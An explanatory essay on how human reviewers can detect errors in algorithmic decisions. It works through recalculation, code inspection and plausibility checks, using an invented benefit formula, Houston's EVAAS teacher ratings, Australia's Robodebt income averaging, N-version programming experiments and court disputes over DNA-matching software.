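# Can a human reviewer find errors in a complex algorithm, and what should the law expect of that reviewer?

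## What does a human reviewer of an algorithm check?

Public bodies and companies use algorithms to calculate benefits and taxes, score loan applicants and select claims for fraud investigation. An algorithm is a set of instructions for completing a task, and the ones discussed here run as software on records about people. Many laws allow the use of such software in serious decisions only if a person looks at the results. The reviewer is the person whose job is to check those results and who is able to change them. Someone who can spot an error but not change the result does not meet this definition. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong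 person, but cannot correct it because they have never received instructions for changing anything in the system.

Lawmakers rely on human reviewers partly because they can consider circumstances that a program's general patterns leave out. Reviewers can also stop a wrong result before it does harm, and they give the affected person somebody to argue with. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, reports a growing view that human involvement is a necessary safeguard against bias and misclassification. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. Organisations have a legal incentive to use reviewers, because data protection law in the EU and the United Kingdom places stricter conditions on significant decisions that software makes alone.

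### Rule-based programs and trained models

A rule-based program applies rules that people wrote, such as a benefit formula or a list of conditions for a licence. Developers build a trained model by giving a computer many past cases. The computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases, so nobody writes down how the inputs lead to the outputs.

Software of the same form can be either a rule-based program or a trained model. A decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, is a rule-based program if a legislator chose its thresholds and a trained model if a computer fitted them to past loan defaults. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, mentions credit scoring with such trees as machine learning in *What is ADM?* (2026). Some systems combine both kinds, as when a trained model produces a score and a written rule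 sends everyone above a certain score to an investigator.

Human review also applies to algorithms that don't use artificial intelligence. Both regulators accept that a program with predefined rules can make automated decisions about people, although the ICO's current draft guidance excludes the simplest cases, such as a payment system that accepts only the cards its owner has chosen.

The kind of software affects how hard the reviewer's work is. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says that a reviewer should find it relatively easy to identify and correct a mistake in a basic system with a small number of explicit rules, but that the errors of machine-learning systems may be hard to identify, understand or fix. Binns and Gallo made the same observation for the regulator in 2019, in almost the same words, in *Fully automated decision making AI systems*. Neither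 text reports a test of it. The observation concerns decisions that somebody has already challenged, so the reviewer has a reason to suspect an error, and its easier case covers only programs with few, clearly expressed rules, which a national benefits system may not be.

### When the review takes place

A reviewer may check a single case before the decision takes effect. For example, a caseworker reads a program's proposed award and approves or changes it before the claimant hears anything. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, the ICO calls this human involvement and expects it in every case. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some people's decisions would then go out without review.

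Review on complaint happens after the software has decided, when the person objects and a reviewer reopens that one case. The regulator, the ICO, calls this human intervention. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it advises organisations to give the reviewer the original facts as well as the data the system used, and to have the reviewer consider any new evidence from the person. That evidence may well include a document the system lacked. But people complain only if they notice something wrong and think it worth the trouble. A claimant has little reason to report an overpayment and may never notice a slight underpayment.

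In a periodic audit, auditors examine the whole system by searching many past results for patterns that can't be seen in a single file. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which a system designer monitors results across many patients for drift (a change in the model's performance over time) and eventually retrains the model. They add compliance oversight, which is done by people who enforce regulations and contracts.

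Audit and case review tend to find different errors, so neither can replace the other. In advice on software that selects people for closer investigation, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) said that a person should assess the selected cases and that the organisation should periodically reassess the risk of discrimination. A caseworker looking at one file cannot see that a model gives higher scores to a particular neighbourhood, while an auditor working from a table of ten thousand scores is unlikely to discover that one claimant's payslip has been misread.

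### Four faults in one benefit calculation

An invented weekly benefit shows what there is to find. A claimant with no earnings receives £100, and the award falls by half of whatever the claimant earns above £20:

award = £100 − ½ × (earnings above £20), and never less than zero

Someone who earns £60 is £40 above the threshold, so they lose £20 and should receive £80. Each fault below occurs on its own.

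Suppose a clerk types the earnings as £600. Half of the excess is now £290, which is more than the whole benefit, so the program awards nothing. The program has worked correctly on a wrong input. Another source of wrong inputs, mentioned by the ICO, is out-of-date data, which can quickly spread an error to large numbers of people.

A coding error lies in the program itself. Suppose a programmer leaves out the threshold, so the code halves all earnings. The claimant then loses £30 and receives £70. Everyone who earns between £20 and £200 a week receives exactly £10 too little. Claimants with no earnings still get the right amount, so a tester who tried only their cases would miss the error.

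Now suppose that the statute exempts the first £40 of earnings, but the designers wrote down £20 and the code follows their instructions exactly. The program pays £80 when the lawful award is £90, so the claimant loses £10, the same as under the coding error. This is a specification error, a fault in the rule that the program then applies correctly. Such errors can arise when people turn policy into code. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that at this step they have to choose which factors to count and which exceptions to foresee.

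In the last case, the benefits office uses a trained model to estimate how likely each claimant is to be committing fraud. The model gives this claimant, who has declared everything honestly, a score of 0.8. A prediction can be wrong like this even when the data and code are correct. The ICO names two causes. The person may be an outlier whose circumstances differ substantially from those in the training data, or a design choice may be open to challenge. For example, developers may sort ages into bands such as 20 to 39 when finer bands might have produced quite different predictions.

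The meaning of "wrong" is less clear here. If the model's scores match real frequencies, about eight in ten claimants with a score of 0.8 are committing fraud and two are not. The score wrongly suggests that those two are committing fraud, though it may be sound as a statement of probability. The ICO holds that a prediction is not inaccurate data if the organisation intends it as a score and not as a statement of fact. On that view, the harm to an honest claimant comes from how the office acts on the score, for instance when it stops a payment because of the 0.8 alone.

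### Three checks, and what each one exposes

A reviewer can look for these faults in three ways. Recalculation means working out the result again, by hand or with a separate tool, and comparing the two results. Inspection means looking for faults in the code, formulas or internal structure. A plausibility check means judging from other knowledge of the case whether the result makes sense. The table splits recalculation in two because the source the reviewer recalculates from matters a great deal.

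| Fault | Recalculation from the system's data and the programmers' rule | Recalculation from the payslip and the statute | Inspection | Plausibility check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input (award £0) | Misses it: £0 again | Exposes it: £80 | Misses it: the code is sound | Likely to expose it |
| Coding error (award £70) | Exposes it: £80 | Exposes it: £80 | Exposes it, if the reader spots the missing threshold | Unlikely: £70 looks normal |
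| Specification error (award £80) | Misses it: £80 again | Exposes it: £90 | Exposes it only if the reader compares the code with the statute | Unlikely: £80 looks normal |
| Wrong prediction (score 0.8) | Running the model again gives 0.8 again | Impossible: the law contains no formula | Uncertain: there is no written rule to read | May expose it, given evidence about the claimant |

Recalculating an award exposes an error only if the reviewer's calculation doesn't contain the same error. A reviewer who copies the clerk's mistaken earnings figure of £600 from the screen can do the arithmetic correctly and still confirm the zero award. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to check the payslip. Similarly, if the reviewer's spreadsheet also exempts £20 because it was built from the same specification as the program, both will calculate £80 for every claimant in the same position, and all of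 them will be underpaid. The reviewer can find the missing £10 only by checking the statute. The ICO has a related concern that reviewers who can see only the data the system used arguably consider no additional factors, so the law may treat the decision as fully automated.

A reviewer has no rule from which to recalculate the fraud score. The statute sets how earnings of £60 affect an award, but no statute sets how those earnings, a recent change of address and a late form should together affect an estimate of fraud. A reviewer who runs the model again can discover that somebody copied the score wrongly or that the software is unstable, but not that the claimant is honest.

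Inspecting code also requires something to compare it with. A programmer who checks the code against the specification will notice if a threshold is missing, but will approve a wrong threshold if the specification contains the same error.

Of the three checks, only the plausibility check can be applied to every row of the table, but it is also the least precise. It works best on gross errors and on facts that the software never had. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an algorithm that treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when the cause is a misplaced comma, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing mistake. It also describes software that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, where the assessor sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer would likewise find an award of £0 suspicious for someone with a small part-time job, but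 general good sense would not reveal that an award of £70 should have been £80.

The plausibility of the fraud score depends on evidence from outside the model, such as bank statements or a letter from the employer. The Dutch authority points out that a risk score without context shows neither what it is based on nor how it compares with other scores. It adds that an assessor with no insight into the algorithm would essentially have to re-evaluate the entire process. The reviewer is then deciding the case afresh, but having seen the score may sway the judgement.

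### Hits, false alarms and what the reviewer knows

Two figures describe how well a reviewer performs. The hit rate is the share of wrong results the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of correct results the reviewer rejects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 awards are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 30 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The hit rate is then 60 per cent and the false alarm rate is 10 per cent. Of the 125 awards rejected, only 30, fewer than a quarter, are actually wrong.

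Neither figure means much alone. A reviewer who rejects every award has a perfect hit rate, while one who approves every award is right 950 times out of 1,000 but catches no errors. Extreme automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result against other evidence or to miss what it fails to report, would also lead a reviewer to approve every award. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish error detection from a more demanding standard they call synergy, which requires the overseer to catch errors and leave good outputs alone well enough that person and machine together do better than either would separately.

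Calculating both rates also requires knowing which results were wrong. For the benefit formula, a payslip and the correct statute are enough to establish that. For the fraud score, the office would have to investigate the claimants the reviewer cleared as well as those the reviewer pursued. An office that investigates only high scores will never have the data to calculate both rates.

A reviewer's ability to catch errors depends partly on diligence, meaning the care they actually take, and partly on three kinds of knowledge. Task familiarity means knowing the work that the algorithm assists, such as benefits law or radiology. A benefits officer needs only task familiarity to recalculate an award from the payslip and the statute. System familiarity means knowing what the system is for, what data it uses and where it tends to fail. It helps a reviewer decide where to look. For example, a reviewer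 who knows that earnings reach the program through a form that a clerk types up by hand may check that form for mistakes. Code familiarity, which inspection requires, means being able to read and test the program or model itself.

The regulators' advice to organisations mostly concerns reviewers' familiarity with the task and the system. The ICO wants reviewers to learn how a system works, what its limits are, when it may mislead and how often it could be wrong. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants them to have the skills to make the decision themselves and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm arrives at its results. It accepts that one person may be unable to specialise in both the decision and the technology, and suggests that assessors then work in a team with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The specification error in the benefit example shows why such a team may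 be needed. The benefits officer knows that the statute exempts £40 but may never see that the program uses £20, while the programmer sees the £20 but has no reason to doubt it.

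## When does repeating the calculation expose an error?

Of the three checks, only recalculation can determine whether an award is right to the penny, and it can do so only under four conditions. The reviewer must know the rule that should govern the case, as it appears in the statute or contract rather than in the programmers' version. The reviewer also needs records that did not pass through the system, such as the payslip in the invented benefit example. The same facts must always give the same answer, so that a difference points to a mistake. The reviewer must also have enough time to do the work.

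A simple benefit award can meet all four conditions, but many real systems don't. In Houston, teachers who wanted to check their ratings had neither the rule nor the records. In Australia, anyone with a calculator could repeat a government department's calculation, but the department was using the wrong rule.

### Teacher ratings in Houston

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District, a public school system in Texas, rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' scores rose on standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with a statistical model called EVAAS. The model compares the average score growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Which of five bands a teacher fell into depended on the ratio of the resulting score to its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A ratio below −2 put a teacher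 in the lowest band. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained why no teacher could check a score. SAS kept its source code secret, even from the district. The district didn't verify the scores or hire anyone to do so, and it conceded that teachers couldn't replicate their own scores from the information available to them. The teachers' expert saw far more of the computer code than any teacher could, but he couldn't reproduce the scores either.

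Missing records were as much of an obstacle as the secret code. Because the model compares pupils across the state, a teacher would have needed the results of other teachers' pupils as well as their own. The district also could not correct one score in isolation. It had told teachers that it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. A rough recalculation would have been of little use to a teacher near the cutoff for the lowest band. A teacher with a ratio of −2.01 fell into that band and one with −1.99 did not, although the expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

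The district asked for judgment without a trial, and the court refused on one claim, that the district was threatening teachers' jobs without due process of law. The judge wrote that, on the evidence so far, teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. He held that if a public agency bases high-stakes decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy. He did not think SAS had to reveal its trade secrets.

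The ruling allowed the claim to go ahead, but the judge did not find that any particular score was wrong. He also distinguished whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method, with the right data and working software, from whether the score measured good teaching. Education Week (2017) reported that the method put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils at risk of lower scores, and a perfect recalculation would reproduce such a bias. The district defeated the claim that the scores had no rational connection with effective teaching, because the constitutional standard of rationality is loose enough to allow imprecise measures.

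The two sides later settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

### Averaged incomes in Robodebt

Recalculation failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme for a reason other than secrecy. Benefit recipients had to report their income every fortnight. From early 2015 to late 2019, the dates given for the scheme by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for these payments, the Department of Human Services compared recipients' reports with employers' figures from the tax office and asked recipients to explain any discrepancy online. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, describes the next step in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. If a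 recipient did not reply, failed to explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the department divided that figure evenly over the fortnights under review.

Suppose a recipient worked for half the year, earning A$1,000 a fortnight and A$13,000 in total, and claimed benefit for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her benefit falls by half of any earnings above A$100 a fortnight. If the department spreads her income over the whole year, it attributes A$500 to each of the 26 fortnights. It would then conclude that it had overpaid her by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$2,600 in all, although she owes nothing because she had no earnings in those fortnights.

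A reviewer who repeats the division will get A$500 again, and adding the 26 fortnights back together will give A$13,000, which matches the tax record. Both checks pass because the tax record gives the correct total but not when the money was paid. The recipient's payslips show 13 payments of A$1,000 and none in the weeks when she was on benefit, so recalculating from them exposes the false debt. The debt results from a specification error, since the software applied the averaging rule correctly.

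Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so a reviewer who tested it only on people with steady full-time work would find no errors. A researcher who reported to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, and that students' earnings fit the tax year badly because it does not coincide with the academic year. The Commission concluded that averaging, as the department used it, "neither produced accurate results" nor complied with the law.

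Before Robodebt, staff made the check that was missing here. They treated a mismatch with the tax office's figures only as a reason to open a file. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, and checked each one for relevant information. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch instead. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Officers would have needed about 26 years to review that many files at the earlier pace.

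Recipients could not easily take over the work. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, so somebody who received a notice in 2016 might have needed payslips from five or six years before.

Some officials noticed that something had changed. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that an employee, Taylor, emailed Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official, about "a very dramatic change" in how it assessed income and calculated debts. In July 2017 a senior director at the tax office, which supplied the income figures, asked the department for an assurance about how it was using them. But the department did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. Being able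 to warn the head of a department is different from having the power to cancel a debt notice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering their feedback.

### Running a trained model again

In the Australian case, a reviewer could work out the right answer from the payslips and the law. There is no such rule for a fraud score, so running the model again can expose a copying mistake but not a wrong suspicion. A trained model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, usually stay fixed while the model is in use. The same input therefore passes through the same numbers, and a matching score shows only that the model ran as built. A different score may mean that someone has altered an input or installed a newer version.

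Some models can give different results on two correct runs. A language model produces text one word fragment at a time, and developers often let chance decide among the most likely fragments. Two runs on the same letter can then produce different summaries without any malfunction. To repeat the first run exactly, the reviewer would need the same model and the same random settings.

A person cannot practically work through a large model by hand. To produce each word fragment, a language model with 7 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 14 billion operations. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would need about 440 years.

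Yet a smaller model would not solve the reviewer's problem. Suppose a model estimates the risk of fraud by multiplying each of 20 facts about a claimant by a fixed weight and adding the results. A reviewer could repeat that with a calculator in a few minutes, but would still get 0.8 for the honest claimant in the earlier example.

### Checking one program with another

When an office knows the rule but has too many cases to recalculate by hand, it can have a second program recalculate them all and send any differences to a reviewer. If each program gets one case in a thousand wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same case only once in a million. Agreement between them would then be very strong evidence that the result is right.

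In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, which involves checking 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Every program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs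 differed from the reference.

Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, which is under 1 per cent. To see what independence would predict, write p₁, p₂ and so on for the programs' failure rates. The chance that no program fails on a given input is then

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

If the programs fail independently, the chance that two or more fail together is 1 minus the chances that none fails and that exactly one fails. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives a figure of about 127 shared failures over a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once. The total was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

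The students' mistakes help to explain the result. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer stores only a limited number of digits. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

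Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had promoted using multiple versions, objected that the students' programming process was casual, the acceptance tests too few and the problem too small. They argued that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, lower than any published from the UCLA experiments, and that the critics had never tested whether their own programs failed independently. A NASA-led group had run that test on 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and had also found that failures were not independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

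Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that programs which fail together do no harm unless their wrong answers are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no usable answer has also failed. That is true of a missile defence system that must keep running. Joseph's objection has more force for a reviewer, because a benefits office can stop and look at a case whenever two programs disagree. It will therefore catch shared failures in which the two wrong answers differ. The figure of 1,255 also overstates what a comparison between one pair would have missed, because it covers failures by any two or more of 27 programs, but it still rules out the one-in-a-million reasoning.

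Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment using the original specification and programs written by AI coding tools. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, they found 429 shared failures, where about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent this. Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

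Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 short programming problems. Majority votes among three or five AI-written programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent of it when the same model had written all of them.

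A second program is therefore worth having, but an office should treat agreement between the two programs as weaker evidence than it seems. The office can avoid the most obvious shared fault, an error in the first program's specification, by having the second team of programmers work from the statute instead, though both teams may still misread an awkward exemption in the same way.

### How many cases to check

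An office without a second program can recalculate a sample by hand. Suppose that a share p of all results is wrong and that the reviewer has a hit rate of s. The chance that a randomly chosen case is wrong and that the reviewer notices is then p × s. The chance of noticing nothing in n cases is (1 − ps) multiplied by itself n times. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error, the office needs to bring that figure down to 5 per cent, which gives

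n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

where ln is the natural logarithm and n is rounded up to a whole number.

| Share of results that are wrong (p) | Cases to check if s = 1 | Cases to check if s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 | 99 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 4,992 |

Recalculation finds common errors quickly, but finding rare ones takes a great deal of work. If each recalculation takes ten minutes, one person would need 832 hours, or about 21 forty-hour weeks, to do 4,992 of them, and would catch about three errors on average.

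The hit rate has to be measured, and it can differ between kinds of fault. For false Robodebt debts, a reviewer who works carefully from payslips may have a hit rate close to 1, while one who repeats the averaging has a hit rate of zero, however careful the arithmetic. When s = 0, the formula has no solution because no number of cases would be enough.

The formula assumes random sampling, in which every result has the same chance of selection. Complaints and files that a fraud model has marked as high risk are not random samples. The formula also assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole and that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each wrong result.

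When a reviewer finds no errors in a sample, the office can estimate how high the error rate might still be, but it cannot conclude that any particular award outside the sample is correct. If a reviewer who catches every error checks 2,995 awards and finds nothing wrong, the office can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. Across a million awards, that could still mean almost 1,000 wrong ones. If the reviewer catches only 60 per cent of errors, the same result is compatible with nearly 1,700.

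An office looking for coding errors may do better to choose some cases deliberately, such as claimants who earn just above a threshold or whose circumstances change during a payment period. Several of the faults in the students' programs in the 1986 experiment appeared only in borderline cases, which a random sample rarely includes. The formula does not apply to deliberately chosen cases, so an office that also wants to estimate its error rate needs a separate random sample.

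## When does reading the program expose an error?

A reviewer who recalculates an award and gets a different figure knows that something is wrong, but not why or how many other people are affected. Someone inspecting the program instead looks for a fault in it and then works out whose results the fault changes, which can expose errors in cases that nobody has sampled. But the program may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

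### Reading, tracing and running

In the invented benefit example, the program with the missing threshold might contain these lines:

    award = 100 - earnings / 2
    if award < 0:
        award = 0

The simplest technique is to read the code beside the specification. The specification exempts the first £20 of earnings and no 20 appears in the code, so the reader has found the fault without opening a single claimant's file. A reader can also trace a case by following it through the program and writing down each intermediate value. Earnings of £60 give £100 − £30 = £70, where the specification gives £80. Or the reader can run the program on chosen inputs and compare its answers with the right ones:

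| Weekly earnings | Award under the specification | Award from the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £100 | £100 |
| £10 | £100 | £95 |
| £60 | £80 | £70 |
| £210 | £5 | £0 |
| £300 | £0 | £0 |

A tester who tries only £0 and £300 gets two correct answers from a faulty program. The most useful inputs lie just above and below each threshold, and a tester has to know the rule or the code to choose them.

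Reading has an advantage over testing when a fault affects very few people. Suppose a programmer added a line that sets the award to zero if a record came from an older computer system and has no end date. A tester would have to try exactly that kind of record to find the fault, while someone reading the program would come across the line anyway. The number of possible tests also grows much faster than the code. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2²⁰, or more than a million, combinations, although each condition may take only a line or two. Reading is weaker when distant parts of a program affect each other or when real records contain something the programmers didn't expect. The reader usually has to run the program to find those faults.

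A reviewer therefore needs more than the code. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, a defence expert listed what he needed to examine a DNA-matching program. Besides the source code, he asked for the requirements and design descriptions, the outside code libraries the program relies on, build instructions, a version that runs, the developer's tests and the record of known bugs.

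Without a specification, a reader can notice a line that would crash the program but can't tell whether a line that halves the earnings is right. Test cases with known answers show whether the program does what the reader thinks it does. A working build matters because the source code handed over may differ from the version that produced the disputed result. For a trained model, these techniques work on the code that prepares the data and runs the model, but not on the numbers fitted during training.

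### How many faults do inspectors find?

Experimenters can measure what share of faults a reviewer finds by using code with known faults. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) reports on 30 developers hired to search a small web application, Anchor CMS, for security flaws. The application had seven known flaws, three of which the researchers had inserted. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better.

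Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist. Some inspectors may therefore have found more real flaws partly because they were more willing to report anything suspicious. An organisation that rewards inspectors for the number of flaws they report would encourage this willingness.

The developers in this experiment knew that they were looking for security flaws, but in everyday work reviewers choose what to look for. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, most of whom reviewed code at least several times a week. When asked which issues they focused on, only nine mentioned security. After the researchers brought it up, 111 said that they always considered it. Embarrassment may have inflated the second number, but the gap suggests that reviewers may overlook a kind of fault they don't have in mind. A research article on HackerNoon describes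 a similar pattern in studies of real review comments, where developers identified certain security problems but caught a relatively low share overall.

Spreadsheets are closer to a benefit formula than a web application is. For *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 per cent of the errors on average, and groups found 83 per cent.

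If every inspector had an independent 63 per cent chance of catching each error, three together would miss only about 5 per cent (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), but the groups missed 17 per cent. Panko found that certain types of error were especially hard to detect, which can explain most of the gap. Suppose individuals catch half of the errors 95 per cent of the time and the other half 31 per cent of the time. Their average is still 63 per cent, but three together would catch about 84 per cent, because they tend to miss the same difficult errors. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment also tended to go wrong on the same difficult inputs.

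Every error the groups found in their meetings had already been found by at least one of the three members working alone, and one group left out an error that a member had caught. An office could therefore have two or three people inspect a formula separately and combine their lists without meeting. The students also overestimated how well they had done when working alone, so the number of planted errors an inspector finds is a better measure of performance than the inspector's confidence.

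These figures come from people who were trying to find faults in small programs. A hit rate of 63 per cent on one spreadsheet is weak evidence of how well an inspector would do on a national benefits system, where they may never reach the faulty line.

### Eight and a half years of reading

The fullest courtroom argument over whether anyone can usefully read a large program has been about DNA-matching software. A crime-scene sample may contain only traces of DNA, or a mixture from several people. For such samples, software can calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the measured DNA if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unrelated person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means that the measurements are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did.

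New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City in 2017. They relied partly on TrueAllele, a program that linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the program's source code to challenge it at a hearing on whether the evidence was scientifically reliable.

Mark Perlin, co-founder of the company that makes TrueAllele, opposed the request. He stated that the program had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years. His arithmetic is right for a reader who works 2,000 hours a year, but the reading speed is his own assumption. At 100 lines an hour, the same reading would take less than one working year.

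Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer who had drawn up the list of materials, replied that he needed to compile and run the code as well as read it. The company had offered to let an expert read it under supervision, with handwritten notes, no internet access and an automatic $1 million fine for breaching confidentiality. The Appellate Division used Perlin's estimate against the prosecution, reasoning that if reading the code by eye took more than eight years, the offer did not allow a meaningful review.

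The court ruled that a defendant can obtain the source code of novel software of this kind, and records of its testing, design, bugs and changes, under an order that protects the company's secrets. The defendant must first show a particular need, and Pickett had done so. Without access, the court wrote, he was left "blindly accepting the company's assertions". The judges did not find an error in TrueAllele, and they expressly declined to infer one from faults in other programs.

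The court gave two main reasons for thinking that the developer's tests were not enough. Analysts can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. Laboratories can mix DNA from known people and see whether the software picks out the right ones, but that doesn't show whether a ratio of 1,000 should have been 100. The court also noted that only seven of 36 validation studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those. None of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

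The prosecution pointed out that professional guidelines for such software call for testing and do not require anyone to read the code, and that eighteen other courts had refused to order access to TrueAllele's code. National Law Review reports that the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit also rejected a defendant's claim to the code, relying on independent testing. The evidence in that case included similar ratios from five unaffiliated programs and a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent. But the programs' makers may share a mistaken assumption, which is a risk in any comparison between programs.

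### The hidden function in New York's program

The New Jersey judges had in mind the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code, and Adams examined it. He found coding errors and, more importantly, found that the program differed from the method its makers had described in their validation studies.

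One function in the program removed data without notifying the user. DNA analysts measure a sample at several places on the genome, called loci, and the function left a locus out of the calculation if certain frequencies at that locus added up to more than 0.97. Neither the published papers nor the validation material that the examiners consulted mentioned this.

The program multiplies the ratios from the loci to get the overall ratio. Suppose three loci give ratios of 20, 50 and 0.1, the last of which is evidence that the suspect did not contribute to the sample. The overall ratio is 20 × 50 × 0.1 = 100. If the program drops the third locus, it reports 1,000, which makes the evidence against the suspect look ten times as strong. Dropping a locus with a ratio above 1 would lower the overall ratio, but the experts the Appellate Division cited said the function tended to overstate the likelihood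 of guilt.

A laboratory analyst looking at the final figure had no reason to suspect that a locus was missing. The validation studies didn't expose the function either. One explanation offered to the court is that somebody added it after a study had finished. The New York laboratory later stopped using FST. Testing a program once can't catch errors introduced by later changes. In Pickett's case, a civil rights group pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on his samples was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

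The evidence that code reading exposed the errors in STRmix, a rival program, is weaker. The New Jersey court initially said that analysts discovered them after the developer had to reveal its code, but later in the same judgment it accepted that testing had detected them first. STRmix (2021) disputed several of the briefs' statements about its software in a published reply. The effect of the errors is also in doubt. Two computer scientists told the court that one fault had affected 60 criminal cases and led to new ratios in 24 of them, but according to a newspaper report the court cited, the old and new ratios appeared to be the same.

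Access to a program doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), Judge Marc Lemieux admitted STRmix evidence after twelve days of testimony and argument. Adams and another computer scientist, Mats Heimdahl, appeared for the defence. Lemieux observed that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review essential but that none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had read and criticised the supporting documents. Their criticism may have been sound, but it didn't identify a fault in the program that the judge could weigh against the prosecution's tests.

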